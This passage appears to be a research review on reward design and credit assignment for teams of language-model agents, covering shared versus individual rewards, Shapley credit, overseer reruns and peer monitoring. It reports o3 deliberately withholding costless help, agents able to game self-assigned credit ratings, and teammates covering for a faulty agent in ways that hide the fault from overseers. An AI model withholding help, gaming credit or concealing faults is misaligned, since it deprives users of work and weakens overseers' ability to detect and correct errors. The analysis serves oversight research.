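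The individual rule's training signal may have added to the problem because it compared each agent's reward with the average of all 32 agents attempting the same problem, including its three teammates. Helping a teammate succeed raised that average slightly and so lowered the helper's own signal. The effect is small, but sending a number brought no improvement in the sender's own answer to offset it.

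What agents learned from shared rewards also carried over to somewhat larger teams. Jha and colleagues trained agents in teams of four and tested them in teams of up to sixteen. Shared rewards outperformed individual rewards by 85 percentage points with six agents, 55 with eight and 18 with twelve, but every method performed poorly with sixteen.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls lazy agents a persistent problem in language-model teams, but they were unlikely to develop in the sorting task under shared rewards. Every number was essential, so a team with a silent member could succeed only by guessing. Giving every member the same reward works well in such a task because one member's failure to contribute changes the result for everyone.

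### When any agent can succeed alone

The other task by Jha and colleagues was a maze of 391 rooms with 27 dead-end rooms, one of which was the exit. Each agent explored its own copy, and the team succeeded as soon as one member got out. A complete search could take 780 moves, more than an agent could usually make, so a team did better if its members searched different branches. The researchers used a larger model for this task, with 1.7 billion parameters, and first trained it on scripted examples in which explorers announced the branch they were taking and reported the ones they had finished.

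| Training | Success with four agents |
|---|---|
| Shared reward, with messages | 90% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 91% |
| Shared reward, no messages | 70% |
| Agents trained alone, best of four attempts | 80% |

Messages made a large difference, but the reward rule did not. The two rules differed by one percentage point, with a standard error of 1.6, so the test could have missed a difference of a few points but not a large one. Jha and colleagues explain that a report from a teammate helps each agent find the exit and earn its own reward.

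That explains why agents would read the reports, but not quite why they would keep sending them. Since the search ended when the first agent escaped, only that agent could earn an individual reward. An agent whose report helped a teammate escape first therefore lost its own chance at the reward. The agents may have kept reporting because the scripted examples had taught them to and the 200 rounds of reinforcement learning were too few to change that behavior. A version with individual rewards and no scripted examples would have tested this, but the researchers did not run one. The maze result is good evidence that individual rewards need not destroy cooperation that agents have already learned, but weaker evidence that they would produce cooperation from scratch.

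Each condition had only one training run. The six repetitions behind each figure varied only the test, so they don't show whether another training run would have given different results. Chance is unlikely to explain an 80-point gap in sorting, but two tasks and two small models can't establish how often real work resembles one task or the other.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) prompted existing models to maximise the whole group's revenue, whereas the experiments above trained agents on the rewards. Ten copies of a model worked through 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks to finish, worth $10,000 each, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sending a piece cost nothing and the sender kept the information, but only the agent that submitted a task earned revenue from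 it.

A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted immediately completed 204 tasks. To find out why models completed fewer, the researchers automated either the requests or the sending. The first three columns of figures are percentages of the program's total, and the last is the change in tasks completed when the agents earned a bonus for sharing.

| Model | Unaided | Automatic requests | Automatic sending | Change with bonus |
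|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +191% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | −5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +1% |

The evidence that o3 withheld help is strong. It performed nearly perfectly when the system sent the information on its behalf, and it explicitly discussed withholding or bargaining in 39% of its private notes, though there was nothing to bargain for. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did so in their notes.

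Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini as unwilling to cooperate, but this classification is less convincing. It answered 95% of requests when unaided, and its notes hardly ever mentioned withholding. Its output fell by two thirds when requests became automatic, perhaps because it could not handle so many at once.

The bonus was $1,000 for each piece of information truthfully sent, a tenth of the value of a task. It nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum, and made little difference to models that already shared freely. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell slightly, but the change was well within the margin of error. Instructions that spelled out the best procedure raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's.

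This bonus was an individual reward for helping, not a shared reward. Under full sharing among ten agents, each would have received $1,000 for every task that anyone completed. The bonus paid an agent $1,000 for sending a single piece of information, even if it never led to a completed task, and some models began sending information that nobody had asked for. The environment ignored duplicates, so agents could not collect the bonus twice for the same transfer. An overseer who pays for help would need a similar safeguard.

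All of these models date from 2025. Newer ones can follow a described incentive very closely when helping means giving up reward, though this varies by model. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) let a model either collect a small reward of its own or give up some reward to uncover a hazard that threatened its partner. He could then calculate how large a share of the team's reward the model would need to gain from helping. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched to helping within about three percentage points of that share, on average. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own reward, although it understood the payoffs.

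### Which features of a task decide between the rules

The choice between shared and individual rewards depends mostly on whether helping a teammate also benefits the helper. If it does, individual rewards may be enough, and they give the overseer more information about each agent. For example, two coding agents that both need the same library working have a reason to fix it even under individual rewards. If helping gains the helper nothing or leaves it worse off, some of its reward has to depend on how its teammates do. Otherwise, an agent that alone knows about a flaw in a teammate's part has no reason to fix it.

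Removing the incentive to stay silent need not require full sharing. In the sorting task, silence was associated with a gain of about 4.3 percentage points in the agent's own success (comparing agents on the same problem) and a loss of about 6.1 points in the team's. Suppose silence caused both differences, and an agent's reward gave a weight of a to the team's success and 1 − a to its own. Silence would then lower the agent's expected reward once 0.061a exceeded 0.043(1 − a), which is when a is above about 0.4. At 0.4, an agent with a wrong answer would still receive 0.6 less than a teammate with a right one, and the overseer could see the difference. The estimate is rough because it comes from teams that had already learned to keep quiet, but it suggests that intermediate weights are worth testing. Jha and colleagues tested only fully individual and fully shared rewards.

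The effect of a shared reward also depends on how many agents share it and how well the team can manage without any one of them. A shared reward reveals a missing contribution immediately when every contribution is essential, but it gives little information about any one agent when many can fill in for each other. In that case, the Cleanup results support sharing within small groups or keeping a modest individual component. They also suggest keeping an individual component when agents need to settle into different roles.

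An overseer can also reward help directly if there is a way to measure it. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), by Yadav and colleagues, describes a method for teams that choose between options using ratings scattered among their members. The method rewards an agent for a message that makes its teammates more likely to pick the right option. If a message raises that probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, the agent earns credit for one bit of information per listener. An invented rating could have the same effect, so the method also has to check that what the agent said was true.

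## Working out each member's contribution

To reward agents for helping, an overseer needs some measure of how much each one helped. Suppose a writer, a tester and a third agent produce a program worth 100. The writer alone would produce one worth 60. The tester alone would produce nothing of value (0) because it would have nothing to test, but its work raises the value of the writer's program from 60 to 100. The third agent does nothing.

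### Three ways to divide a result

An equal split credits each agent with 33.3. It requires no information about who did what, and the idle agent gets as much as the writer.

An agent's leave-one-out credit is the team's result minus the result the team would get without that agent. Without the writer there is no program, so the writer's credit is 100. The tester's is 100 − 60 = 40, and the idle agent's is 0. These credits add up to 140, more than the program's value of 100, because 40 of that value requires both the writer and the tester, and each gets credit for all of it.

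The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does add up to the team's result. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and write v(S) for the result that a group S would achieve. Then

Shapley value of i = average over all joining orders of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)].

The writer adds 60 if it joins before the tester and 100 if it joins afterwards, an average of 80. The tester adds 40 if it joins after the writer and 0 if it joins before, an average of 20. The idle agent always adds 0.

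Now replace the idle agent with a second tester that finds exactly the same faults as the first.

| Team | Rule | Writer | Tester | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third agent idle | Equal split | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| | Leave-one-out | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| | Shapley | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Third agent a second tester | Equal split | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| | Leave-one-out | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | Shapley | 86.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

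Leave-one-out credit gives both testers 0, since either can leave without changing the result. An overseer who concluded that testing was useless and dismissed them both would lose 40. In the Shapley calculation, a tester adds 40 only if it joins after the writer and before the other tester. That happens in one of the six possible orders, so each tester gets 40/6, or about 6.7. This gives the testers some credit for their joint contribution, although the team would lose nothing by dismissing just one of them.

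But leave-one-out credit gives better incentives. Suppose the tester in the first team could raise the result from 100 to 110 through effort equivalent to 7 units of reward. Its leave-one-out credit would rise by 10, which justifies the effort, but its Shapley value would rise by only 5. An agent can't affect what the others would achieve without it, so leave-one-out credit gives it the full value of any improvement it makes. The Shapley value splits the improvement between the tester and the writer, so it can encourage free riding much as equal shares do. Training rewards don't have to add up to the team's output, so the total of 140 isn't a problem in training.

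Both measures depend on how the team would have done without some of its members, which the overseer has to estimate or find out by running the task again. For a team of nine, leave-one-out credit takes nine extra runs. An exact Shapley value takes 510, one for every smaller group, and a team of a hundred would need more than 10^30. Averaging over a random sample of the orders in which members could join takes fewer runs but gives an approximate value.

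### Early methods

Researchers were using leave-one-out comparisons to train small learning agents long before language models. Zarov and colleagues trace this work to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, whose difference rewards (2001) subtract from the team's reward what it would have earned with the agent absent or doing something fixed. COMA (2018), short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, keeps the agent in the team but compares its chosen action with the average of the actions it might have taken. A separate network estimates how those alternatives would have turned out, so the team doesn't have to try them.

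Value decomposition trains a network to calculate the team's expected reward from one number per agent. The earliest version adds the numbers. A later version, QMIX, allows more complicated combinations as long as raising one agent's number never lowers the team's expected reward. That condition suits agents that work separately, but it is doubtful for agents that talk to each other, because a clear and confident message can help one teammate and mislead another.

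Later results suggest that teams may not need these specialised methods. Zarov and colleagues cite two studies, from 2020 and 2022, in which agents trained by a standard algorithm on the team reward alone did as well as agents trained by the specialised methods on benchmarks based on the video game StarCraft.

### How a reasoning agent became lazy

ReMA is a method for training two language-model agents to solve mathematical problems together. A planning agent sets goals and checks progress, a reasoning agent does the calculations, and they take turns until they have an answer. Both agents are the same model with different instructions, and both receive the same reward, based on the final answer. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, reports that ReMA training lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 500-problem MATH500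 benchmark from 75.0% to 74.4%. After training, the reasoning agent often gave a blank reply or repeated what the planning agent had written.

The researchers measured each agent's influence by hiding each message from the model and recording how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero during training, while the planner's grew. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6% but did not restore the reasoning agent's influence to its level before training.

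The researchers attributed the laziness mainly to ReMA's training procedure rather than to the shared reward. The procedure divided the learning signal for each attempt by the number of turns it took. If a two-turn attempt and a six-turn attempt both succeed with a signal of +1, each turn of the short attempt gets 1/2 and each turn of the long one gets 1/6. Training therefore favours the short attempt, and attempts with a lazy partner tend to be short. When both attempts fail, the formula penalises the short one more, although the paper claims the opposite. A signal of −1 becomes −1/2 per turn in the short attempt and −1/6 in the long one. The bias towards laziness should therefore come from the successes.

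The repaired method, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

1. It no longer divides by the number of turns.
2. It adds credit for influence, measured by how much a message changes the probability of the next one. A single message gives an unreliable estimate, so the method averages over messages with similar meanings from different attempts. The researchers compare this to the averaging in a Shapley value.
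3. It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a reward if discarding that work made a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable.

| Average over seven mathematics benchmarks | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Two agents had done worse than one before the repair, but they did better after it. Credit for influence seems to matter most. Removing it lowered the 7B model's accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 52.3% to 45.3%. Accuracy fell to 47.9% when the researchers restored the division by turns, and to 50.6% when they removed restarts.

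Dr. MAMR still rewards both agents for the final answer, so a shared reward need not make one of them lazy. Switching to individual rewards in response to ReMA's failure would have left the faulty division in place. High influence also doesn't mean that a message was helpful. A message that misleads a teammate is highly influential too, and only the reward for the final answer counts against it.

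### Running the team without one member

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, measure whether a member's presence helped. In their teams, a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. Their method, CCPO, handles each problem as follows:

1. The team attempts the problem four times.
2. The Solver makes four more attempts without seeing any of the Thinker's reasoning.
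3. The method pairs each team attempt with a solo attempt and subtracts the solo score from the team's. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Thinker gets +1 if only the team succeeded, −1 if only the Solver alone succeeded, and 0 otherwise.
4. It rescales these credits and compares each with the average for the same problem to get the Thinker's training signal.
5. The team has no answer without the Solver, so the method can't compute the Solver's credit in this way. The Solver's reward is a blend of the team's score and its own solo score, and the team's score counts for more if the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

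If the Solver could have managed alone, an idle Thinker gets 0, whereas a shared reward would give it full marks.

Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score does not change the average training update, because the Thinker's writing cannot affect an attempt in which the Solver doesn't see it. The subtraction can make the updates less noisy, but only if the solo score is a better reference point than zero.

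That comparison is a weak test, because GRPO, the training procedure in the main experiment, already subtracts the team's average score on the problem. After that subtraction, the solo attempts can add noise. Suppose the team gets a problem right four times out of four and the Solver alone gets it right twice. The results give no reason to prefer any of the Thinker's four texts, and a shared reward neither reinforces nor discourages any of them. CCPO reinforces the two that happened to be paired with failed solo attempts. Such errors cancel out over many problems, but the theorem gives no reason to expect CCPO to beat a shared reward under GRPO.

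In practice it did slightly better on MATH500 and gave mixed results elsewhere. AMC23 is a smaller set of competition problems.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

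The gains on MATH500 are 5 to 11 problems out of 500. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra computation for the solo attempts. All four models improved, which is mildly encouraging, but OLMo 3 scored lower with CCPO (84.4%) than with a shared reward (87.0%) under a different training procedure (GSPO).

### Letting the agents rate each other

Li and colleagues also tested SEPO, a method that needs no extra attempts. The Thinker and the Solver each rate their own contribution and the other's, and the method converts the ratings into shares that add up to 1. A checker then scores the answer as +1 or −1, and each agent's reward is this score with a small adjustment.

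Suppose the Thinker's share in one attempt is 0.6, and its average over the team's attempts at the same problem is 0.5. The adjustment is a fifth of the difference, or 0.02. The Thinker receives 1.02 and the Solver 0.98 if the answer is right, or −1.02 and −0.98 if it is wrong. The agent with more of the credit therefore gets a larger reward for a right answer and a larger penalty for a wrong one. The adjustment is always too small for a wrong answer to earn a higher reward than a right one.

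The two adjustments cancel, so the agents cannot both gain by inflating each other's ratings, but one can still gain at the other's expense. Its best strategy is to claim a large share when it expects the answer to be right and a small share when it expects it to be wrong, regardless of what it contributed. The ratings could therefore reflect the agents' confidence in the answer more than their honest opinions about who did the work.

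Under GSPO, SEPO matched the shared reward on MATH500 with OLMo 3 (87.0% each) and beat it with Qwen2.5 1.5B (59.2% against 57.8%). On AMC23, SEPO did better than the shared reward with OLMo 3 and worse with Qwen. Li and colleagues conclude that both of their methods generally beat a shared reward under GSPO, which overstates these results. Individual credit may well help a two-agent team a little, but these experiments are too small to show whether it does.

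### Whether a large team needs individual credit

Two larger systems address the same difficulty in opposite ways. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among up to 100 subagents that work in parallel, over up to 1,500 coordinated steps. Training updates only the orchestrator. The subagents run on frozen earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers like any other outside information.

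The report gives two reasons for freezing them, unstable training and ambiguous credit. A right answer does not show that every subagent worked well, and a wrong one does not show that they all made mistakes. With one learner, the developers no longer have to divide credit among learners. The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (creating subagents) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + quality of the final result

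The first part keeps the orchestrator from doing everything itself. That part alone would encourage it to create subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards finished subtasks. Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, after which only the final result is rewarded.

Frozen subagents cannot learn to work better as a team, and freezing them doesn't show which of the orchestrator's own decisions mattered. The May 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* argues that a single team reward is too coarse for long runs. One message pointing out that a plan won't work could rescue a run of 1,500 steps, but a shared reward would reinforce it no more than routine messages.

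In November 2026 Zarov and colleagues showed that flat credit can nevertheless train a whole team. Their model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters and plays both the manager and the specialists. The recipe has these main steps:

1. The researchers first fine-tune the model on 38,374 examples written by another model.
2. They then set it tasks from 147 training environments, including software projects, financial simulations and research problems. About 80% of attempts use a team and the rest a single agent.
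3. Each attempt has a time limit, which rises from two hours to just over five. Only rewards earned before the limit count, so dividing up the work pays if it gets more done in time.
4. The procedure compares the team's total reward with the totals of other attempts at the same task, in groups of 16, and gives every member the resulting signal.
5. Teams that hire fewer specialists than their budget allows lose some reward. Without this penalty the manager might never learn to use a team.

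The signal isn't perfectly flat, because the procedure ignores the text of any agent that gets stuck repeating itself. Detecting that fault doesn't require estimating the agent's contribution.

Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Teams of up to eight specialists then beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and scored 3.6 percentage points higher on average across all 16. Some of that gain comes from the team writing more than the single agent. The table includes a single agent that had to write as much as the whole team, and eight agents that worked separately before a ninth run of the model chose the best answer.

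| Benchmark | One agent | Team | One agent, as many tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On the benchmarks where the team beat the single agent, the agent that wrote as much as the team recovered about four fifths of the advantage, but the team took about a third of the time. Two other models did worse on most benchmarks when the researchers put them into the same kind of team, which suggests that Avalon-M1-Mini's training had taught it something about working in a team.

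This is good evidence that a team of nine can learn without individual credit. Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with individual credit, so it is unknown whether the team would learn faster or better that way. They also lacked the computing power to train a single agent with the same resources for comparison. They needed large batches of attempts to average out the noise, and they doubt that the recipe alone would work for hundreds of agents. *Kimi K2.5* may therefore be right to avoid flat credit for a swarm of 100.

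Some of the nine may also have contributed little. A team with a budget of four specialists scored 45.2% on the olympiad proofs, better than the team of eight. In long software and trading tasks, the amount of code grew roughly as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so doubling the specialists added only about a third more code. Many of those tasks had a fixed end point, which limited how much code there was to write, but a flat signal would look the same whether eight specialists each did a little less or four did the work and four did nothing.

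### Credit for learning and blame for a failure

Training can tolerate very poor estimates of credit as long as the errors average out. Attribution has to be right about one particular failure.

Suppose the Solver gets 60% of problems right with or without the Thinker. The Thinker's true contribution is 0, and the average of CCPO's comparisons will approach 0, typically coming within one percentage point over 10,000 attempts. But if the team fails once and the overseer runs the Solver alone to see whether the Thinker was to blame, there is a 60% chance that the Solver will succeed and the overseer will wrongly blame the Thinker. More solo attempts would show that the Solver usually succeeds alone, but the overseer would also have to repeat the team's attempt to discover that the team usually succeeds too.

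Leave-one-out credit can also fail to identify a faulty agent. Suppose a four-part program is worth 1 if all the parts work and 0 otherwise, and one agent's part is faulty. The team's result is 0, and it is still 0 without that agent because the program then lacks a part. The faulty agent's leave-one-out credit is therefore 0, the same as everyone else's. To find the fault, the overseer has to replace the agent with a competent one, which would raise the result to 1. If two agents' parts are faulty, replacing either agent alone changes nothing, so neither appears to be at fault until both are replaced. A Shapley value computed over replacements would assign each of them half of the loss.

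The comparison also depends on which agent is used as the replacement. If a writer relied on a false figure from a researcher, an exceptionally careful replacement would have checked it, but a normal one would not. Whether the writer is at fault depends on whether checking was part of its job, which can't be determined by calculating contributions.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, explains when rerunning a task measures an action's real effect. The overseer has to restore the situation just before the action, try both the action and an alternative, and let everything afterwards follow the same rules. This is hard because feeding the earlier conversation back to a model does not restore the files, web pages and programs that the agents had been changing.

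Without such reruns, a written log may not show even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an example that can be adapted to a coding team. An agent runs an extra test on half of its tasks, depending on something the log doesn't record, and the team succeeds every time. If the test was essential on those tasks and would have been harmless on the others, running it raises the success rate by 50 percentage points on average. If it was unnecessary on those tasks and would have broken the program on the others, running it lowers the rate by 50 points. The logs would be identical in both cases. So when a model picks out the crucial step from a log, its answer is a prediction, which the overseer can check only with reruns or further information.

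An overseer can thus have a well-trained team and still be unable to explain its failures. Conversely, an overseer who gives every member the same reward in training can still explain the few failures that matter most, by saving copies of the agents' files at regular intervals and rerunning those failures. This takes far less work than estimating every member's contribution in every training run.

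### Members that are copies of one model

Attributing a result to one member assumes that the members are distinct. In Avalon-M1-Mini's teams, all the agents have the same parameters, and a specialist differs from the others only in its instructions and in what it has read and done so far. Zarov and colleagues compare the shared parameters to a gene pool, in which training reinforces the roles that did well. ReMA's planner and reasoner also share their parameters.

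Individual credit means something different when one model plays every role in the team. Lowering the tester's reward changes that shared model, so it may also change how the writer behaves. Training can still produce a lazy tester beside a hard-working writer, because the model can learn to respond differently to different instructions, but the laziness is then the shared model's learned behaviour in that role. Teams that mix different models, as some of Li and colleagues' do, are closer to a team of separate people, and so are *Kimi K2.5*'s orchestrator and frozen subagents.

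The manager in Zarov and colleagues' teams can fire a specialist, but any replacement it hires is the same model, so replacement may not help. To check, an overseer could restore the situation before the mistake and run that step ten times. If the mistake occurs once, the original agent was probably unlucky, and another attempt should fix it. If it occurs nine times, the cause lies in the instructions, what the agent had read, or the model itself. The overseer could then repeat the step with a fresh copy that has the same job but none of the old messages. If the mistake disappears, something in those messages caused it, possibly a teammate's error. If it remains, the likely cause is the instructions or the model, and a fault in the model could affect every other member of the team.

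## Noticing a faulty teammate

Rerunning a step helps an overseer only after somebody has noticed a fault. When teammates read each other's work, one of them will often notice first. But a team can notice a fault, and even repair it, without naming the member responsible, as when an agent rewrites a teammate's faulty part.

### What a team total leaves out

An overseer who sees only the team's total may not notice a faulty member. Suppose a sound agent's score on a task averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a faulty agent averages 8. In the total, ordinary variation in all the agents' scores obscures the missing 2 points. If the scores vary independently, the number of tasks needed for the shortfall to reach two standard errors grows in proportion to team size.

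| What the overseer sees | Standard deviation per task | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty agent's own score | 2 | 4 |
| Total of a team of 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Total of a team of 100 | 20 | 400 |

After those 400 tasks the overseer would still know only that the team was underperforming, whereas the overseer could also identify the faulty member from individual scores. Individual records produce false alarms. After any four tasks, two or three of the 99 sound agents would have scored just as far below average by bad luck, so an overseer who compares many records needs a stricter standard. The overseer can keep these records even if every member gets the same reward.

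### Why sharing might make teammates watch each other

When agents share rewards, each has a stake in its teammates' work. Some economists have argued that such a stake makes colleagues watch each other, which could offset part of the free riding that sharing causes.

The main example in Varian's *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (1989) is the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which lent small sums to poor villagers in groups of about five. Each member borrowed for a separate project, but if one fell behind on payments, the whole group could lose its credit. Two members borrowed first, and the others got their turn only if those two repaid. A bank can't afford to investigate people who borrow $70, but their neighbours already know who is reliable. Varian cites a recovery rate of 98%, compared with 30 to 40% for conventional lenders in the country.

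His model of how groups form shows how much members need to have at stake to refuse a bad partner's bribe. A good borrower turns a loan of 1 into V, and a bad borrower loses it all. The bank interviews one member of each group at random and then lends to everybody or nobody. Good borrowers prefer good partners, but a bad borrower can bribe its way in by splitting its whole loan among the n others. They refuse the bribe only if a good project more than doubles the money (V > 2). If the bank lends to members in turn and stops after a failure, a bad partner may also prevent the others from getting loans. They then refuse whenever V is more than 1 + 2/(n + 2), which is 1.33 for a group with four good members.

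The argument that shared rewards make members watch one another has three premises. Members must be able to see what their colleagues do, be able to penalize slacking, and gain enough from better work to make the effort worthwhile. Varian mostly assumes that watching takes no effort. If it does take effort, members can free ride on each other's watching as well as on each other's work.

Suppose that checking a teammate's part reduces an agent's own reward by 0.1 and leads to a repair that adds 1 to the team's total. If each member receives the team's average, the checker gains 0.25 from the repair in a team of four, which is more than it loses by checking, but only 0.05 in a team of twenty. Giving every agent the full total raises the gain to 1 at any team size, but each agent would still prefer that another did the checking. When agents choose independently, and each checks with the probability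 that leaves the others indifferent between checking and not checking, nobody checks about 3% of the time with three potential checkers and nearly 10% of the time with 99. An overseer can avoid this by assigning the check to a particular agent.

Varian also proves that the overseer gains more from a monitor who helps, by making good work a dollar cheaper for the worker, than from one who punishes, by making slacking a dollar more expensive. Both make slacking less attractive compared with working, but help also makes the job more appealing, so the overseer can pay less for it. This advantage doesn't carry over to training. An AI agent can't turn down the job, so only the difference between working and slacking matters, and equal amounts of help and punishment change that difference equally.

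### Evidence from borrowers and workers

Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, attributed much of Grameen's success to peer monitoring, but noted that it shifts risk from the bank to neighbours who are less able to bear it. Two later randomised trials in the Philippines tested whether shared liability was needed. One removed it from existing groups, and the other assigned villages to shared or individual liability (Gine and Karlan, 2014, *Group versus individual liability*). After three years, borrowers with individual liability were no more likely to default than those with shared liability, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Group versus Individual Liability for Microfinance Borrowers in the Philippines*.

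This is strong evidence that those groups didn't need shared liability for repayment. It is weaker evidence that peers didn't matter, because the groups kept meeting every week under both rules, and members may have been just as embarrassed to miss a payment in front of their neighbours.

Embarrassment and resentment matter in the economists Kandel and Lazear's 1992 theory that peer pressure can counteract free riding in partnerships. In *Peers at Work* (2006), Mas and Moretti tested for such pressure among cashiers at an American supermarket chain. Customers join the shortest queue, so a slow cashier leaves more work for the others. Because the tills recorded every item, the researchers could measure each cashier's speed over two years and see how it changed when colleagues started or finished a shift.

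Cashiers worked about 1.7% faster when their colleagues' average usual speed was 10% higher. Slow cashiers responded most, and fast ones did not slow down to match slower colleagues. The effect depended on which way people faced. Cashiers sped up when a fast colleague could see them, as the 2009 journal version also reports, but not when they could see the fast colleague without being seen. The effect was stronger between people whose shifts often overlapped. These results fit social pressure much better than inspiration by example.

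The cashiers' pay hardly depended on their output, however, so the study did not test shared pay, though it does support the premises about seeing colleagues and making them uncomfortable. *Input Allocation, Workforce Management and Productivity Spillovers* (Amodio and Martinez-Carrasco, 2015) found the opposite peer effect at an egg plant in Peru, where workers produced less, and at lower quality, when their colleagues' output rose. The paper attributes this free riding to how managers decided whom to dismiss.

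The experiment in *Profit Sharing and Peer Reporting* varied the reward rule, and workers who shared in profits were more willing to give management accurate information about their peers.

For AI agents, some of the three premises hold much better than others. Agents can often read everything a teammate has written, far more than a cashier sees. Whether they can penalize slacking depends on what the overseer allows, such as letting a manager agent fire a specialist. They may have no counterpart to shame. A model trained on human writing may also watch its teammates, or fail to, for reasons unrelated to its reward.

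### Four agents in a kitchen

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tested what language models do about a faulty teammate. Four copies of GPT-5.4 mini had three minutes to serve as many soups as possible in a simulated kitchen. Two fetched ingredients, one sliced, and one cooked and served. They could talk in a shared chat while they worked.

In most of the 720 episodes, Player 2, which fetched tomatoes, had hidden instructions to misbehave in about 30% of its relevant actions. In one version it agreed to do a job and then did something else, in another it took over its teammates' jobs, and in the third it left ingredients on tables far from where the next cook needed them. The table gives averages over 90 episodes per condition, all with the standard instructions about monitoring teammates.

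| Player 2's fault | Soups served | First sign of awareness (action number, out of 250) | Teammates named Player 2 | Named it and described the problem in one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | | | |
| Broke its promises | 6.0 | 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Took over others' jobs | 6.3 | 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Misplaced ingredients | 4.7 | 77 | 97% | 31% |

For each type of fault, teammates named Player 2, the faulty member, in at least 88% of episodes. But some messages would have named Player 2 even if it had done nothing wrong, because whenever work stalled, the software prompted an agent to speak, and the agent had been instructed to address one specific player by name. The researchers coded the chat only in episodes with a faulty member, so there is no rate of false blame to compare with the 88%.

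Naming was also most common for misplaced ingredients, the fault that teams handled worst. When Player 2 misplaced ingredients, the other agents noticed that tomato slices were missing but not that the tomatoes were on the wrong table. In 64 of the 90 episodes, they repeated a request, such as asking Player 2 to bring a slice, without adding any information. A broken promise was easier to diagnose because an agent could compare what Player 2 had just said with what it did next.

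Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover when a single message both blames the right member and describes the problem. After teams noticed the fault, their serving rate clearly rose if the faulty member was the promise-breaker, but not reliably if it was the agent that misplaced ingredients. Within each condition, episodes with such a message had slightly higher scores. With the promise-breaker, for example, teams that named Player 2 averaged 5.9 soups, and those that also diagnosed the problem averaged 6.4.

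The explanation is plausible, since a teammate who knows what is wrong can work around it. But the researchers didn't control what the agents wrote. A fault that is easy to describe may also be easy to work around, and a team that is doing well may have more time to write informative messages. An experiment that gave the diagnosis to only some teams would show whether the diagnosis itself helps.

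### Covering for the faulty agent

Teammates often dealt with Player 2, the promise-breaker, by doing its work themselves. In 48.3% of the messages that tried to correct the problem, the speaker changed its own plans instead of telling Player 2 what to do. For example, one agent said the tomatoes were already in the pot and that it would go and serve. Doing Player 2's work was the right choice in this kitchen because the researchers had fixed Player 2's behaviour, so complaining could not have changed it.

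Covering for the faulty member makes the fault harder to notice for an overseer who sees only the number of soups served. Teams with the promise-breaker served an average of 6.0 soups (standard deviation 2.8), and fault-free teams served 7.4 (standard deviation 2.1). If both counts roughly follow a bell curve, a team with the faulty member would serve more soups than a fault-free team about one time in three.

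Economists have studied a similar problem with insurance. Grameen's borrowers promised to help any member in difficulty. Varian shows that such help benefits the lender when it protects members against bad luck that the lender can't observe, but harms the lender when it smooths out the gains and losses that the lender uses as incentives. *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* (1991) finds that mutual help is useful if the helpers can see each other's effort perfectly and harmful if they know no more than the insurer does.

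By the same reasoning, covering for a teammate that was unlucky does the overseer little harm. If the teammate is faulty, covering hides the drop in output that would have prompted an investigation and, when the team shares a reward, keeps the faulty agent's reward from falling. Agents could avoid this by leaving a note whenever they cover for a teammate, which the overseer could read later.

### The cost of looking for culprits

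Heo and colleagues also gave some teams stronger instructions to identify who was causing a breakdown and confront that player directly. They compared 30 matched pairs of episodes for each condition.

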